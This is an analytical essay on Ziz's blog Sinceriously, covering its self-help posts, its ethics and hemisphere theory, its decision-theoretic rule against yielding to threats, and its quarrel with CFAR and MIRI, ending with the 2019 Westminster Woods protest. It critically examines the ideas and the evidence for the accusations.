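# Sinceriously: Ziz's blog, its ethics and decision theory, and its quarrel with CFAR and MIRI

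## Where the blog came from and how it began

Sinceriously was the personal blog of a writer known as Ziz, identified in court records and the press as Ziz LaSota. She posted there from about 2017 to 2019. The early entries gave advice on motivation and habits. She wrote them for readers who already shared many of her assumptions, so a newcomer needs to learn those assumptions first. Later entries set out a theory of the mind and an uncompromising ethics, and she ended by accusing two Bay Area nonprofits, CFAR and MIRI, of serious wrongdoing. The blog became widely known only in 2025, when investigators and the press linked people associated with its author to six violent deaths.

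### The community around the blog

The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, a series of blog posts by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think more rationally, and around LessWrong, the forum where his readers gathered. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan describes the community from the inside, drawing on interviews with ten people who had been in or near its more troubled offshoots. Brennan argues that readers of the Sequences pick up an implied promise that there is a learnable art of thinking and that whoever masters it can join a small elite shaping the future of humanity. Brennan considers the promise false. Rationalists also prize two habits that matter for nearly everything Ziz wrote. "Taking ideas seriously" means noticing all the implications of a belief and acting on them, and "agency" means being ready to pursue a goal by unusual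 means or against the rules.

Many rationalists expect somebody to build an artificial general intelligence soon, and human extinction to follow unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it. Someone who believes this may find it hard to care about an ordinary career. The worry is also common in effective altruism, a neighbouring movement whose members try to work out how their money and working hours can do the most good. The Nation (2025) notes some overlap between the two movements. Effective altruists coined the term "earning to give" for helping by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary.

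The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how to make advanced AI safe, mostly by mathematical means. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed techniques for clearer thinking and taught them at workshops. According to Brennan, CFAR's staff tried most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and kept whatever seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. The Nation reports that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, partly funded both organisations. Anyone who wanted to work on the risks of AI had good reason to live near them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the workshops and meetups were held and rents were notoriously high.

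### Ziz's way in

*Net Negative*, a long memoir on the blog, describes Ziz's arrival. She wrote it from what she calls "old frayed" memories, mainly of 2016. She was already vegan when she heard of LessWrong through Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. When she learned that superhuman AI might be coming, her main concern was how to make it benefit all sentient life, human and animal.

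In 2012 Ziz started donating to MIRI. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, had publicly invited people to discuss how the arrival of such an AI could turn out better, and Ziz took up the invitation to ask whether she should switch to research or earn to give as a computer engineer. As Ziz remembers it, Salamon suggested that it would have a higher expected value to go to graduate school, find a co-founder there, drop out, and donate the proceeds of start-ups. Ziz enrolled in a master's degree and dropped out, but she met nobody she thought would make a good co-founder. She also went to a CFAR workshop. Salamon told her that she could be strategically important, and helped her get away from the influence of a thesis adviser whom Ziz describes as abusive.

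In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a lecture on what he came to call inadequate equilibria, situations in which something stays broken even though many people would gain from fixing it. Ziz missed it, so she rounded up five people who wanted a repeat and presented them to Yudkowsky as a sample of the demand. He shouted to the room to ask who wanted to come, and about thirty people did. The lecture included a method for finding start-up ideas, in which a founder looks for something broken in the world and checks it against a list of obstacles that founders cannot remove, such as regulation or network effects. If nothing on the list explains the problem, perhaps nobody capable has thought of the solution. In 2015, when Ziz applied to start-ups for a job that would let her move to the Bay Area, she asked each one about its business model and applied Yudkowsky's test to the answer.

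According to The Independent's summary of the blog, Ziz lost job after job following the move and drifted between insecure temporary lodgings. But she was getting closer to the people she had come to join. In 2016 CFAR accepted her for its Workshop on AI Safety Strategy, which required participants to read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dense book on how a machine might come to outthink humanity. She timed herself on random passages, concluded that the book would take up most of her free time until the workshop, and read it. The workshop included "Hamming circles", in which everyone else spent twenty minutes on the most important problem in one person's life, and "doom circles", in which the group told each member, bluntly but with compassion, why they were doomed. The lecturers also said that most people who entered the field would probably do more harm than good. The memoir takes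 its title from that idea, and what Ziz heard about her own case contributed to her later quarrel with CFAR and MIRI.

Ziz first tried to solve the problem of housing. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, Gwen Danielson recalls meeting Ziz at LessWrong meetups in Berkeley in 2016, while Danielson was living on a sailboat bought as a cheap home. In January 2017 Ziz offered to pay the docking fees in return for a place on board. A couple of months later the two conceived Rationalist Fleet, a small group of boats where people working on AI safety or in effective altruism could live cheaply. They reasoned that people who paid little rent would not need corporate jobs and could give their time to this work. That year Ziz acquired the Caleb, a tugboat from the Second World War, in Alaska, and the group sailed it to California, but they could not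 manage the upkeep. Danielson shut the project down in 2019 in favour of designs for custom camper vans, and now describes the years from 2018 to 2022 as basically ineffective. The news article *How a ‘vegan cult’ left a trail of death across America* reports that the Caleb ended up as a rusted hulk in shallow water near Half Moon Bay.

### The blog as an object

People who read Sinceriously today generally use a mirror, a copy of the site at another address, which is also the source of the *Net Negative* text used here. Long extracts from other posts survive in essays by people who argued with them. Some posts are short pieces of practical psychology, while *Net Negative* is more like testimony. It opens with a content warning and a note on how far to trust the author's memory, refers to several people by letters ("Person A") because the workshop had a confidentiality rule, and includes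 Ziz's afterthoughts in square brackets. The blog's comment section is a poor guide to her readership, since Danielson reports that one person later admitted to writing most of the anonymous comments from around the time of the 2019 protest.

New readers first struggle with the blog's vocabulary. Ziz gave private meanings to ordinary words such as "good", "justice" and "alive", and sorted people into "vampires", "zombies" and "revenants". Much of the rest comes from fiction. Danielson remembers long conversations about characters from the web serial *Worm*, the video game *Undertale* and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and says that Ziz always tended to express ideas through stories she knew well. Apollo Mojave, in *The Zizians*, a guide written to warn people away from Ziz, argues that the jargon cuts followers off from everyone else, because few outsiders will take the trouble to learn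 it, and that anyone who does learn it begins to use Ziz's moral judgements as plain description. Danielson was a close friend and Mojave an open opponent, so neither is a neutral witness to Ziz's motives. But the effect Mojave describes does not depend on motive, because a reader who agrees to call most of humanity "zombies" has accepted one of Ziz's judgements before considering her arguments.

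### The early posts

The early advice rests on a division of the person into two parts, which Ziz called core and structure. Mojave defines core as whatever in a person chooses a strategy, and structure as everything that follows from the choice, including skills, habits and the person's sense of who they are. Suppose someone settles early in life on winning approval. Good manners, a respectable career and a reputation for kindness may all grow from that choice, and all of them would be structure. Mojave adds that in Ziz's theory the core cannot change. If so, a New Year's resolution is also structure, and it will hold only as long as it serves the core's existing goal.

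The early post "Self-Blackmail" shows what this meant in practice. It survives in long quotations in *self blackmail and alternatives*, an essay by someone who had discussed the subject with Ziz in person. Ziz once kept a computer file in which she wrote down commitments. If she ever failed to carry one out, the file would lose its power for good, so every new task she entered put the whole record at risk. The threat enforced itself, because if she had broken one commitment and kept using the file successfully, she would have proved that a single failure had no consequences, and the extra incentive would have disappeared.

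She used the file to get more work out of herself, and found that it divided her into two roles. A "commander" made the hard decisions in advance, while the "commanded" suffered but had the comfort of not having to choose. In that second role, she could be "a relatively shortsighted animal" and trust that things would work out. The arrangement lasted about half a year, until she demanded too much of it on too tight a deadline. After that she had to make hard decisions all the time, and she thought this made her decisions better.

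The usual case for binding oneself rests on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue rewards that are close in time. In a simple model, a reward is worth its size divided by one plus the delay in days. A reward of 10 that is six days away is then worth about 1.4, and a reward of 6 that is five days away is worth 1, so the person prefers the larger one. Five days later, the smaller reward is available at once and worth 6, while the larger is a day away and worth 5, so the person switches. A commitment made on the first day would prevent the switch. Ziz grants that this happens but denies that it is the only reason the two selves disagree. The commander plans from a distance and can miss things that are visible only up close, which is why the collapse could have been an improvement.

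Her example is her own time at graduate school. She could not make herself do what her adviser had told her to do, and she put this down to *akrasia*, the philosophical term for acting against one's own better judgement. Later she came to think that her reluctance was a sign that the adviser was bad for her, and perhaps graduate school too, and that a stronger will would have kept her there longer. She could grasp the problem only when the work was directly in front of her.

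Ziz made the same complaint about Beeminder, a service popular among rationalists that charges users money when they miss their goals. It is better designed than her file, since a user who fails can pay and start again. But she thought its users were "practicing being blackmailed" and losing the ability to notice, in the moment, what they wanted and what means they had, and to work out the best way to get it. This kind of reasoning is her alternative to willpower. Danielson calls these posts the "Fusion sequence" and says they are about internal cohesion and self-trust, written partly to continue CFAR's ideals and partly to rebut the "self-extortion" then common in the community.

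The term "fusion" contrasts with the psychiatrist George Ainslie's earlier account of willpower as a bargain among a person's successive selves, in which today's self keeps a rule because a lapse today would excuse a lapse tomorrow. Ziz's file was a treaty of this sort. Under fusion, the person has worked out what the conflicting urges are for and acts on all of them at once, so there are no separate parties left to bargain. Why this state would be pleasant is much clearer than how anyone reaches it.

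The evidence for all this is thin. It consists of one person's half-year with a file and her later reading of an unhappy spell at university. The argument is also weakest where the self in the moment is least trustworthy. *self blackmail and alternatives* broadly agrees with Ziz and calls such techniques imprudent for ambitious goals, yet its writer still keeps a rule of recording every use of nicotine. The rule does not forbid smoking and is easy to keep, so it never builds up the pressure that broke Ziz's file. For larger aims, the essay recommends looking for decisions that make sense only if one will follow through. Someone who expects to train twice a week might buy equipment for a home gym, after asking whether the purchase would really lead to the training and whether the whole result would be better than doing nothing. One commenter objected that this is blackmail again, with money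 as the hostage. The essay's answer is that the chance of wasting the money is a reason against buying, not a threat to frighten anyone into exercise.

Other readers who rejected Ziz's ethics also found something of value in this part of her work. On LessWrong, a severe critic of her circle conceded that her account of the core was very close to the critic's own thinking, but still considered hyperbolic discounting a further cause. Another reader downvoted *self blackmail and alternatives* before reading it, arguing that attention rewards murderers, then read it and withdrew the vote. Danielson has since broken with Ziz's philosophy on several points, but still finds only two slight mistakes in the ideas Ziz started with, which are a taste for dark imagery and a cynicism about institutions borrowed from Venkatesh Rao's essays on office politics.

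Ziz used the dark imagery to make a point about altruism. Ziz often talked about "light side Sith", figures from *Star Wars* fiction who combine the altruism of the Jedi with the passion and ambition of the Sith. As Danielson explains it, they stood for the belief that real altruism comes from the heart, not from social pressure or self-restraint. Ziz thought power would reveal what people already were, which in many cases would be something like Darth Vader and in a few would be compassionate.

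## The blog's ethics and its rule of never giving in

The *Star Wars* imagery accompanied an ethics that looks contradictory at first. In her post "My Journey to the Dark Side", Ziz told readers to reject morality altogether. Yet she judged nearly everyone around her by a far stricter standard than most people use, and saw ordinary meat-eating as an atrocity. She combined these views with a theory about the two halves of the brain and a rule, drawn from decision theory, of never giving in to a threat.

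### Rejecting morality

In "My Journey to the Dark Side," Ziz told readers, "Never do the right thing because it's the right thing." She also told them not to think in terms of rightness, except to predict how other people would think. She still wanted them to act on whatever feeling had first made them want to do right, but without relying on a concept they had learned from society.

In *Net Negative*, Ziz explains why she decided to think of herself as a villain and face other people's disapproval directly. She thought that all of society's concepts of morality were corrupt, and that people could use any fear of their disapproval to corrupt her too. She also worried constantly that she would absorb the rationalists' values if she began to feel that they were her own group.

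At the 2016 workshop she explained this to someone she calls Person B, who replied that it was basically Satanism with villains from *Star Wars*. Person B also contrasted two kinds of power, named after gods from an essay well known to rationalists. Moloch gives power to anyone who throws what they love into the fire, but then everyone does it and nobody ends up ahead. Elua's power comes from people agreeing not to make that sacrifice. Ziz felt outclassed but did not accept Person B's argument. She thought her own ideal was so "light" that it became "dark", and summed it up with a scene from the cartoon *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, in which a gentle young hero hesitates to kill a conqueror and a predecessor tells him that his duty to the world comes before the purity of his own spirit.

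Ziz was ready to give up happiness, reputation and the comfort of feeling innocent if that would help save the world. She thought betrayal could be heroic. If someone accused her of betraying them, and she could truthfully answer that they had betrayed "the sentient", she would feel good about it.

To find what was wrong with society's morality, Ziz started from one rule she already rejected, looked for similar rules, and treated the opposite of each as a suggestion until she had traced the whole set of connected rules. Her example was old-fashioned sexual morality, where someone who sees nothing wrong with sex outside marriage might go on to question the condemnation of homosexuality. She kept the rule against sex between adults and children, however. She reasoned that a superintelligent machine could talk her into anything, which would make her consent meaningless, and that adults have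 the same advantage over children.

Ziz considered moral progress "completely predictable", and thought that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had foreseen most of it, including moral concern for animals. But she denied that pleasure could sum up everything of value, so Mojave's conclusion that she and her circle equate real morality with Bentham's utilitarianism is wrong in her case. She also rejected negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which can seem to favour destroying the world.

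Ziz had left herself as the only judge of which of her method's suggestions were good. Her listeners at the workshop raised the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each take some drastic step alone, the one who takes it tends to be the one who most overestimates its value, so all of them should be more cautious than their own judgement suggests. Ziz answered that this hardly applied to her, since nobody else had her information and values. Asked what would follow if those values were wrong, she took them for granted in her reply, saying that if they really did favour the end of the world, then its end would be a good thing, and she had better work that out. In any case, she had already decided to try to save it.

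### Animals and the word "good"

In *Net Negative* Ziz calls people who eat meat "flesh eating monsters". She counts animals as people, so she concludes that meat-eaters have made a hell on Earth for far more people than they have helped. She considered "carnism", the blog's word for the acceptance of eating animals, a literal holocaust. When she compared animals to babies, some rationalists answered that eating human babies would be fine too, as long as the babies were not somebody else's property. Their consistency horrified her. When asked what she would want to do in a perfect future, she described mourning in an endless meadow of clover, where she would not have to worry about stepping on insects. She would want to know how many animals she had killed before becoming vegan and, if possible, who they were.

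A story about four ants, which Mojave quotes from the memoir, shows how far this concern extended. Ziz wanted to shower before work, but there were ants in the bathtub. She considered going to work unwashed or moving the ants with paper and a cup, but she killed them. She presumed that, given what was at stake for the world, smelling bad at work would do more harm than the deaths of "4 basically-causally-isolated people". She did not know whether ants had feelings, but she made herself feel what she was doing because they might have been people.

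Mojave takes the story as evidence that Ziz gives animals and insects about the same moral worth as human beings. That reading is fair if one adds that she doubted whether an ant is anybody at all. But at the end of the story, Ziz kills four ants that she thought might be people so that she can take a shower. Her equal concern did not rule out killing when the expected benefit was large enough.

The same reasoning might excuse eating meat. Someone at the workshop told Ziz that they had been a vegetarian before they started working on AI risk, and had far more energy once they ate meat again. Ziz conceded that her own morality, as far as she could explain it, supported their choice. She stopped judging them for it but did not feel moved to do the same. If the fate of the world can justify a shower, it can also justify a researcher eating meat, so her condemnation of meat-eaters has to rest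 on something besides equal concern.

Part of it rested on what she thought meat-eating revealed about people, and what they would do with a superhuman AI. Ziz did not trust most people's indifference to produce a good universe, even if a civilisation with that much technology made meat without animals and nobody had a reason to farm them. The flyer for the 2019 protest, which Mojave quotes, makes the same point: "Indifference is not enough". She was right that the lack of a motive for cruelty is a weak guarantee of kindness. But what people eat when the alternatives are inconvenient is poor evidence of how they would treat animals if kindness required no sacrifice.

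In a society where nearly everyone eats animals and thinks it permissible, people who take their morality from society will learn to do the same. Ziz could therefore call morality a trap and carnism monstrous without contradicting herself, as long as her feeling for animals came from somewhere deeper than social teaching. Once she was sure it did, she no longer needed to play the villain. In a later passage that Mojave quotes, she wrote that her values "just happen to correspond as well as language can expect" to the word "good", which she called "our word". She thought people who built the acceptance of carnism into that word were using it deceptively, and she would not let them talk her into calling herself a villain.

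This argument explains why a compassionate person in a cruel society might do well to ignore what others call moral, but it doesn't help anyone tell who is compassionate. Someone whose deepest feelings are selfish gets the same advice to follow them, and Ziz accepted that. In the post "Neutral and Evil" she recommended that readers who recognised themselves in her description aim for "lawful evil", a term from role-playing games, meaning that they should stay able to cooperate with others. When she reclaimed the word "good", she brought back much of what she had told readers to discard, because she was again judging people by a standard that applied to them whether or not they felt moved by it.

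### Two people in one brain

Ziz explained who is good with a theory of the brain. Her best guess in "Choices Made Long Ago" was that the values of a person's core, the part that chooses, are "hardly mutable at all". She came to believe that every human literally has two cores, one in each hemisphere of the brain. In a glossary, she wrote that each half is self-aware, that the two can differ in values and gender, and that they often want to kill each other.

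According to Mojave, Ziz thinks that a nongood core can use its full powers only to survive or to protect its offspring, because a kind of filter otherwise holds them back. In a few cores the filter has broken, so these "good" cores can use their full powers for others. A "single good" person has one good core and a "double good" person has two. Only the double good are capable of wholehearted altruism.

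Mojave estimates that about 95% of the population is nongood, about 5% single good and 0.25% double good, assuming that a person's two cores break independently. These figures are inconsistent. The 0.25% figure is 5% of 5%, which implies a 5% chance that any given core is good. But then the share of people with exactly one good core would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If 5% of people really are single good, the chance *p* for each core has to satisfy 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.05. That makes *p* about 2.6% and the share of double good people, *p*², about 0.07%, or one person in 1,500 rather than Mojave's one in 400. The mistake may well be Mojave's own, and correcting it would not make the theory any better supported, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

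The theory mattered more in practice as a way of settling arguments. Mojave reports that Ziz believes she is double good and tells almost everyone she recruits that they are single good. A follower's disagreement with her can then be explained as coming from their nongood half. The only way to confirm that someone was single good was to ask Ziz, though altruists may find each other, and her circle may really have contained many single good people, if such people exist.

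Neuroscience gives little support to the idea that each head holds two people. The hemispheres specialise, and most people rely mainly on the left one for grammar and speech, but nearly every complex task uses both. When surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between them, each half loses access to some of the other's information, yet patients typically keep a unified sense of self. People with dissociative identity disorder experience several identities, but often more than two, and each identity can use both hands.

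Ziz's circle also experimented with "unihemispheric sleep", trying to rest one half of the brain at a time. Mojave describes the practice as disorienting and a means of manipulation. Mojave's account assumes that each eye serves a single hemisphere, but each eye serves both, sending the left half of what it sees to the right hemisphere and the right half to the left. The method could not have rested only one side, although lack of sleep could easily leave people confused and suggestible.

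Mojave may not describe the method correctly. One sympathetic reader of the blog has said that Mojave made the procedure up. If so, the point about the eyes counts against Mojave's version but perhaps not against what the group did. Mojave did not invent the practice itself, though, because Ziz mentions in the post "Punching Evil" that she stumbled into using unihemispheric sleep to keep watch while alone.

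### From Newcomb's problem to the refusal of threats

The rule about threats has a more respectable origin, in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box and an opaque one, and a player can take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The player chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes and left.

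One argument for taking both boxes is that nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box, so taking both always brings in $1,000 more. Yet people who reason this way usually find the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, those who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares of MIRI, supports taking one box. Under this theory, people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts it, including in the predictor's forecast. The forecast and the choice match because both depend on the same procedure, not because the choice changes the past. Mojave describes the player as choosing between strategies, not outcomes.

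Some threats have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Suppose a blackmailer can tell in advance who will pay. He gains nothing by threatening a person who won't, and carrying out the threat would take time and put him at risk, so he leaves that person alone. Once a threat has arrived, paying may well be better than suffering the harm, just as taking both boxes looks better than taking one once they are on the table. But the blackmailer picks people who would pay at that point.

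Game theorists had reached similar conclusions without a new decision theory. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an introduction to the economist's book on bargaining and threats, quotes Schelling's observation that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because the blackmailer knows that the victim can no longer afford to pay. Potential victims can also create such a penalty themselves. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of someone who publicly announces that she would never give in, so she would lose her credibility if she did.

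Ziz's circle made this a rule for every conflict. By Mojave's account, they think it is never valid to surrender, because surrendering is a strategy that invites coercion, while fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. One of their phrases for this is "collapse the timeline", presumably because the timeline in which someone makes the threat never happens.

Ziz had earlier been more cautious. She recalls in *Net Negative* that in 2016 she did not really believe in applying timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, between humans, but she tried it anyway. She had offered to let several people judge whether her efforts would do the world more harm than good, and to leave the field permanently if they thought so. She then wondered whether she was "timelessly obligated" not to kill herself after such a verdict, since judges who foresaw her death might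 be reluctant to give the correct answer. This is a sensible use of the theory, because the judges would have spent at least a day evaluating her, and what they expected her to do could have affected their decision.

### When refusing pays

How well the rule works depends on who is making the threat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a known yielder is threatened every time and loses 100 by giving in. A known refuser loses nothing if the other side gives up in advance, but loses 1,000 if the threat is made and carried out anyway. If that happens a fraction *q* of the time, the refuser loses 1,000*q* on average, which is less than 100 only when *q* is under 10%. The refuser's average loss is 20 when *q* is 2%, but rises to 500 when *q* is 50%, which is five times the yielder's loss.

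The threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from the harm, so it drops as the harm grows. If the harm is 100,000, refusing is better only when fewer than one threat in a thousand would come regardless. The rule is therefore hardest to defend where the penalty is death or decades in prison. With the original harm, the threshold is 10%. It would be 5% if known yielders faced a threat only half the time, or 20% if half of the people who threaten a refuser were bluffing.

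Police and courts are far outside this range. Police officers make much the same demand of everyone, whether or not the person seems likely to give in, and can send for more force if someone resists. Courts also have a reason to be firm with people who defy them, because letting one person off would weaken the threat against everyone else. So *q* is close to 100%, and in the example refusing leads to a loss of about 1,000, compared with 100 for yielding. Mojave makes the same point in terms of power, arguing that people who cannot make a fight hard enough on the other side will end up in a cell or dead. Mojave also suspects that the rule helps explain why the protesters in 2019 screamed at the police who had surrounded them, but admits that this is speculation.

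The rule also causes trouble when both sides have committed themselves. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver blocks a road with his car, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. The other driver will normally stop, but if he has sworn never to stop, they crash. A state that always enforces its laws and a person who never surrenders are in the same position, and the person usually comes off worse. The rule would also weaken any threats from Ziz's own side. Mojave reports that Ziz supports "Nuremberg Trials" for people who ate meat, to be held after superhuman AI arrives. If meat-eaters adopted her rule, the prospect of a trial would give them no reason to stop eating meat.

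Functional decision theory does not itself imply that one should never give in. Someone who follows it compares policies by their results, which depend on whether other people's behaviour responds to the policy. A boulder rolling towards someone on a road would roll the same way whatever that person had resolved to do, so someone following the theory would step aside. Most people who make threats are more responsive to a policy of resistance than a boulder is, but less so than Newcomb's predictor, and how responsive a particular blackmailer, employer or police officer is is a question of fact. Many of them know little about the person they are threatening, and some are too angry or confused to calculate anything. Ziz also could not have derived the rule mathematically, because researchers had not worked out a complete formal version of the theory for conflicts between several agents. She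 needed the additional claim that people who use coercion nearly always foresee who will resist and leave those people alone.

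## The complaints against CFAR and MIRI and the 2019 protest

Ziz's refusal to give in came to extend to CFAR and MIRI, the two organisations that had drawn her to the Bay Area. She said someone at CFAR had led her to think she was a danger to the cause, and that the community discriminated against trans women. She also accused MIRI of using donations to buy a former staff member's silence, and objected that people working on AI safety ignored animals. In November 2019 she and three others protested at a reunion of CFAR's workshop alumni, where police arrested all four.

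Much of Ziz's case rests on her memory of a single workshop in 2016. She returned to the workshop site to jog her memory while writing *Net Negative*, and she warned readers that she had guessed at the order of some events. Most of her accusations that go beyond the workshop are in her comments under the post, where she put off giving some of her reasons until later posts. One commenter confirmed being present in 2017 when Person A, the workshop contact Ziz talked to most, gave her permission to tell a few carefully chosen people. This is decent evidence that Ziz and Person A had discussed something sensitive, but not that Ziz remembered the words correctly.

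CFAR's brief public reply came from Dan, a staff member, who wrote on LessWrong after the protest that most of the complaints were "false or hard to follow". He did not say which ones he considered false. He added that some people were looking into the complaints, but that a public thread was the wrong place to go into details.

### "Net negative"

Ziz was already afraid of doing harm when the lecturers warned that most newcomers probably would do harm. She had heard that Shane Legg supposedly urged MIRI in its early days to work on deep learning, persuaded no one, and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. She thought this had very likely made things worse, and she recognised herself in him. She had also just given up a start-up idea, an app that would have used a loophole in the prostitution laws, because Person A told her that anything disreputable could make the field lose its legitimacy.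 So she asked Person A whether they expected her to be net negative, and they said yes.

Person A thought Ziz would most likely do a little good, but that a small chance of serious harm outweighed it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm give an expected value of 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. Ziz replied that she cared mostly about the small chance of an enormous success. If 1 percentage point of that 90% were instead a chance of doing 1,000 units of good, the expected value would rise to about +8.9. The answer therefore depended on rare outcomes whose probabilities neither of them could measure.

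When Ziz asked what harm they had in mind, Person A mentioned some kind of "drama" that would damage the rationality community. They suggested psychedelic drugs, and later a long course of "circling", an exercise in which members of a group describe their feelings about one another as they arise. By the end of the week Person A thought Ziz would probably not be net negative if she took such a course, and Ziz started an application.

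By her own account, Ziz asked for the verdict, proposed leaving the community if several judges agreed with it, and saw Person A reverse it within days. This makes it unlikely that Person A had simply set out to drive her away. It was still reckless to say this to someone who took it as a possible reason to kill herself. The verdict was also unreliable, since a course of circling could reverse it.

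Ziz later decided that Person A had been screening out potential whistleblowers. A reader objected that someone hiding a scandal would be unlikely to hint at it to a person they considered unstable and likely to cause drama. Ziz answered that Person A had enjoyed having power over her and could rely on "betrayal blindness", the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's term for how people fail to notice wrongs by those they depend on. That is possible, but it makes her theory very hard to test, because both secrecy and candour would count as evidence of a cover-up. Her claim that Person A's fear of her was a self-fulfilling prophecy is more plausible.

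### Trans women

Ziz is a trans woman. In 2016 she had decided not to transition, partly because she expected investors to discriminate against her and leave her with less to give. She recalls that Person B did not believe her when she said she was a woman, and that Person A asked intrusive questions about her sexuality. She took the questions as a test of whether she was really a deluded man, and answered them because she thought the fate of the world might be at stake.

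If her memory is right, the questions were improper and had nothing to do with AI safety. But she also remembers that at the end of the week Person A told her she should transition and might take a year off to do it. She was never sure whether Person A believed the theory she thought was behind the questions.

Her account of one exchange weakens the complaint further. Person A asked how she would retaliate if they used what she had told them in confidence to get her out of the community. She said she would probably write a LessWrong post saying that they thought she would be bad for the world because she was trans. Half of her wondered, "Did I just threaten to falsely social justice someone?" The other half thought that the charge might well be true and that she needed to deter them in any case, an early form of her rule of never giving in.

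In the comments, Ziz extended the accusation to "much of the community at large" and said that other evidence had fully convinced her. The memoir contains no evidence about whom CFAR or MIRI hired, funded or turned away, which would be needed to show that they discriminated. The issue mattered even more to her because she thought trans women were unusually well suited to AI safety research.

### The former staff member and the donations

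By the time of the workshop, a website had accused people connected with MIRI of sexual misconduct and a cover-up. The allegation is unproven. Ziz told Person A that she was 95% or 98% sure it was false. Person A very cautiously asked, "What if it were true?", and a small part of Ziz took the question as a confession. She privately raised her estimate that the allegation was true, though not above 50%, and would not give a figure above 10% aloud.

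She later wrote that several people who were involved, or knew those involved, had told her that the cover-up was real and that MIRI had paid the blackmailer. When a reader asked for the bare facts, she replied, "Accounts conflict and come from varying degrees of untrustworthy people." This fairly described her evidence, but she did not soften the accusation.

A LessWrong administrator who had asked people at MIRI gave a very different account. He said that a former staff member had set up the site after MIRI refused to rehire him, that the two sides had settled under a non-disclosure agreement which left the man with no more money than he had started with, and that the man had made up essentially all the salacious claims. This account is also second-hand, and the administrator did not know whether any money had changed hands, though he had heard a rumour that the man wanted some earlier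 donations returned. The agreement may explain the silence of MIRI's staff, which at least one reader had taken as a sign of guilt.

Ziz believed a payment would have been wrong under decision theory as well as ethically. She thought MIRI's leaders had behaved like causal decision theorists, who consider only what their choice can still bring about, even though their institute worked on decision theory. One defence of paying is that blackmail isn't worth repeating if the blackmailer loses money overall. If a victim pays $1 million to someone who has spent $1.5 million on lawyers, the blackmailer loses $500,000. But a critic of this defence pointed out that the next blackmailer could find a lawyer willing to work for half the proceeds and come away with $500,000. A known payment therefore still encourages blackmail, even if the first blackmailer lost money.

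Nobody has publicly shown that MIRI paid anything, though any payment would presumably have come from donors. Settling an employment dispute would not prove that the site's claims were true.

### Animals

Ziz feared that an AI built to serve human wishes would disregard other animals. Yudkowsky had proposed giving such an AI a goal called "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. She was worried that he seemed to use "sentient" (able to feel) where he meant "sapient" (able to reason).

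Person A urged Ziz to cooperate with other people by letting them adjust her values a little. Ziz asked whether Person A would adjust their own values on a planet whose inhabitants valued some random alien property instead of sentience, and were about to build a machine that would wipe out sentient beings to make more of it. In this scenario, Person A had the property and would survive. Person A said they really would come to care somewhat about the property, in return for the inhabitants caring somewhat about what Person A valued.

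It is a consistent answer, but it shows why Ziz distrusted the arrangement. Animals have nothing to offer in such a trade, so they depend entirely on people who already care about them, and every concession those people make is at the animals' expense. Her argument is much better than her evidence that MIRI's work would leave animals out, which consists of a few conversations and one man's choice of words. If people who knew more and had thought longer would care about animals, a machine following Yudkowsky's proposal would protect them. Ziz had some reason to expect this, because she believed in predictable moral progress, but she did not trust meat-eaters to come to care about animals.

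### Why CFAR stopped inviting her

A CFAR co-founder had tried to keep Ziz out of one of its fellowships because of strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, including her theory about the hemispheres, but a committee overruled the objection. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting her. Dan wrote that three of the four protesters had been to a CFAR workshop and that CFAR had banned two of them before the reunion over "a bunch of concerning things they've done". The LessWrong wiki's *Westminster Woods Protest* quotes CFAR as citing "prior erratic behavior" as the reason, but the page was written mostly by AI, so it is useful mainly as a guide to other reports.

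None of these statements describes the behaviour in any detail, so an outsider can't tell whether the ban was fair. Ziz already believed that the organisation got rid of people who might expose it, which gave her an explanation for the ban. She also complained that rationalist forums had banned her for repeating the accusation against MIRI. The LessWrong administrator remembered only a three-month ban on some of her group for spamming a thread for questions to CFAR, and said he would not ban anyone for writing up the allegations, even if they were false.

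### The protest at Westminster Woods

Before the protest, Ziz sent a mass email to people at CFAR and MIRI at 3:36 a.m., according to the LessWrong wiki, which cites court records. She accused both of ethical breaches and urged readers to return to the hopes the organisations were founded on.

The reunion was planned for the weekend of 15 November 2019 at Westminster Woods, a camp in the redwoods near Occidental, California. The fullest official account is *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019), by the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office. Deputies went to the camp at about 3:40 p.m. that Friday and found a small bus and a box truck blocking the driveways, and a Toyota Prius near the main office. The four protesters wore black hooded robes, gloves, silicone shoe covers and Guy Fawkes masks like those in the film *V for Vendetta*. Two had walkie-talkies, one had a body camera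 and one had pepper spray.

A sheriff's lieutenant told The Press Democrat that only 12 adults from the group the protesters had come to confront were at the camp (*Deputies working to identify suspects in Camp Meeker incident*, 2019). But 24 children from Marin County, who had come for a separate event, were on a ropes course about a mile away. The lieutenant compared the police response to one for "an armed person at a schoolyard". A SWAT team searched every building and the bomb squad checked the vehicles while a helicopter circled, but the search turned up no gun. Some of the camp's staff had barricaded themselves in the cabins. Police drove about 36 people out in an armoured vehicle, and about 50 left the camp in all.

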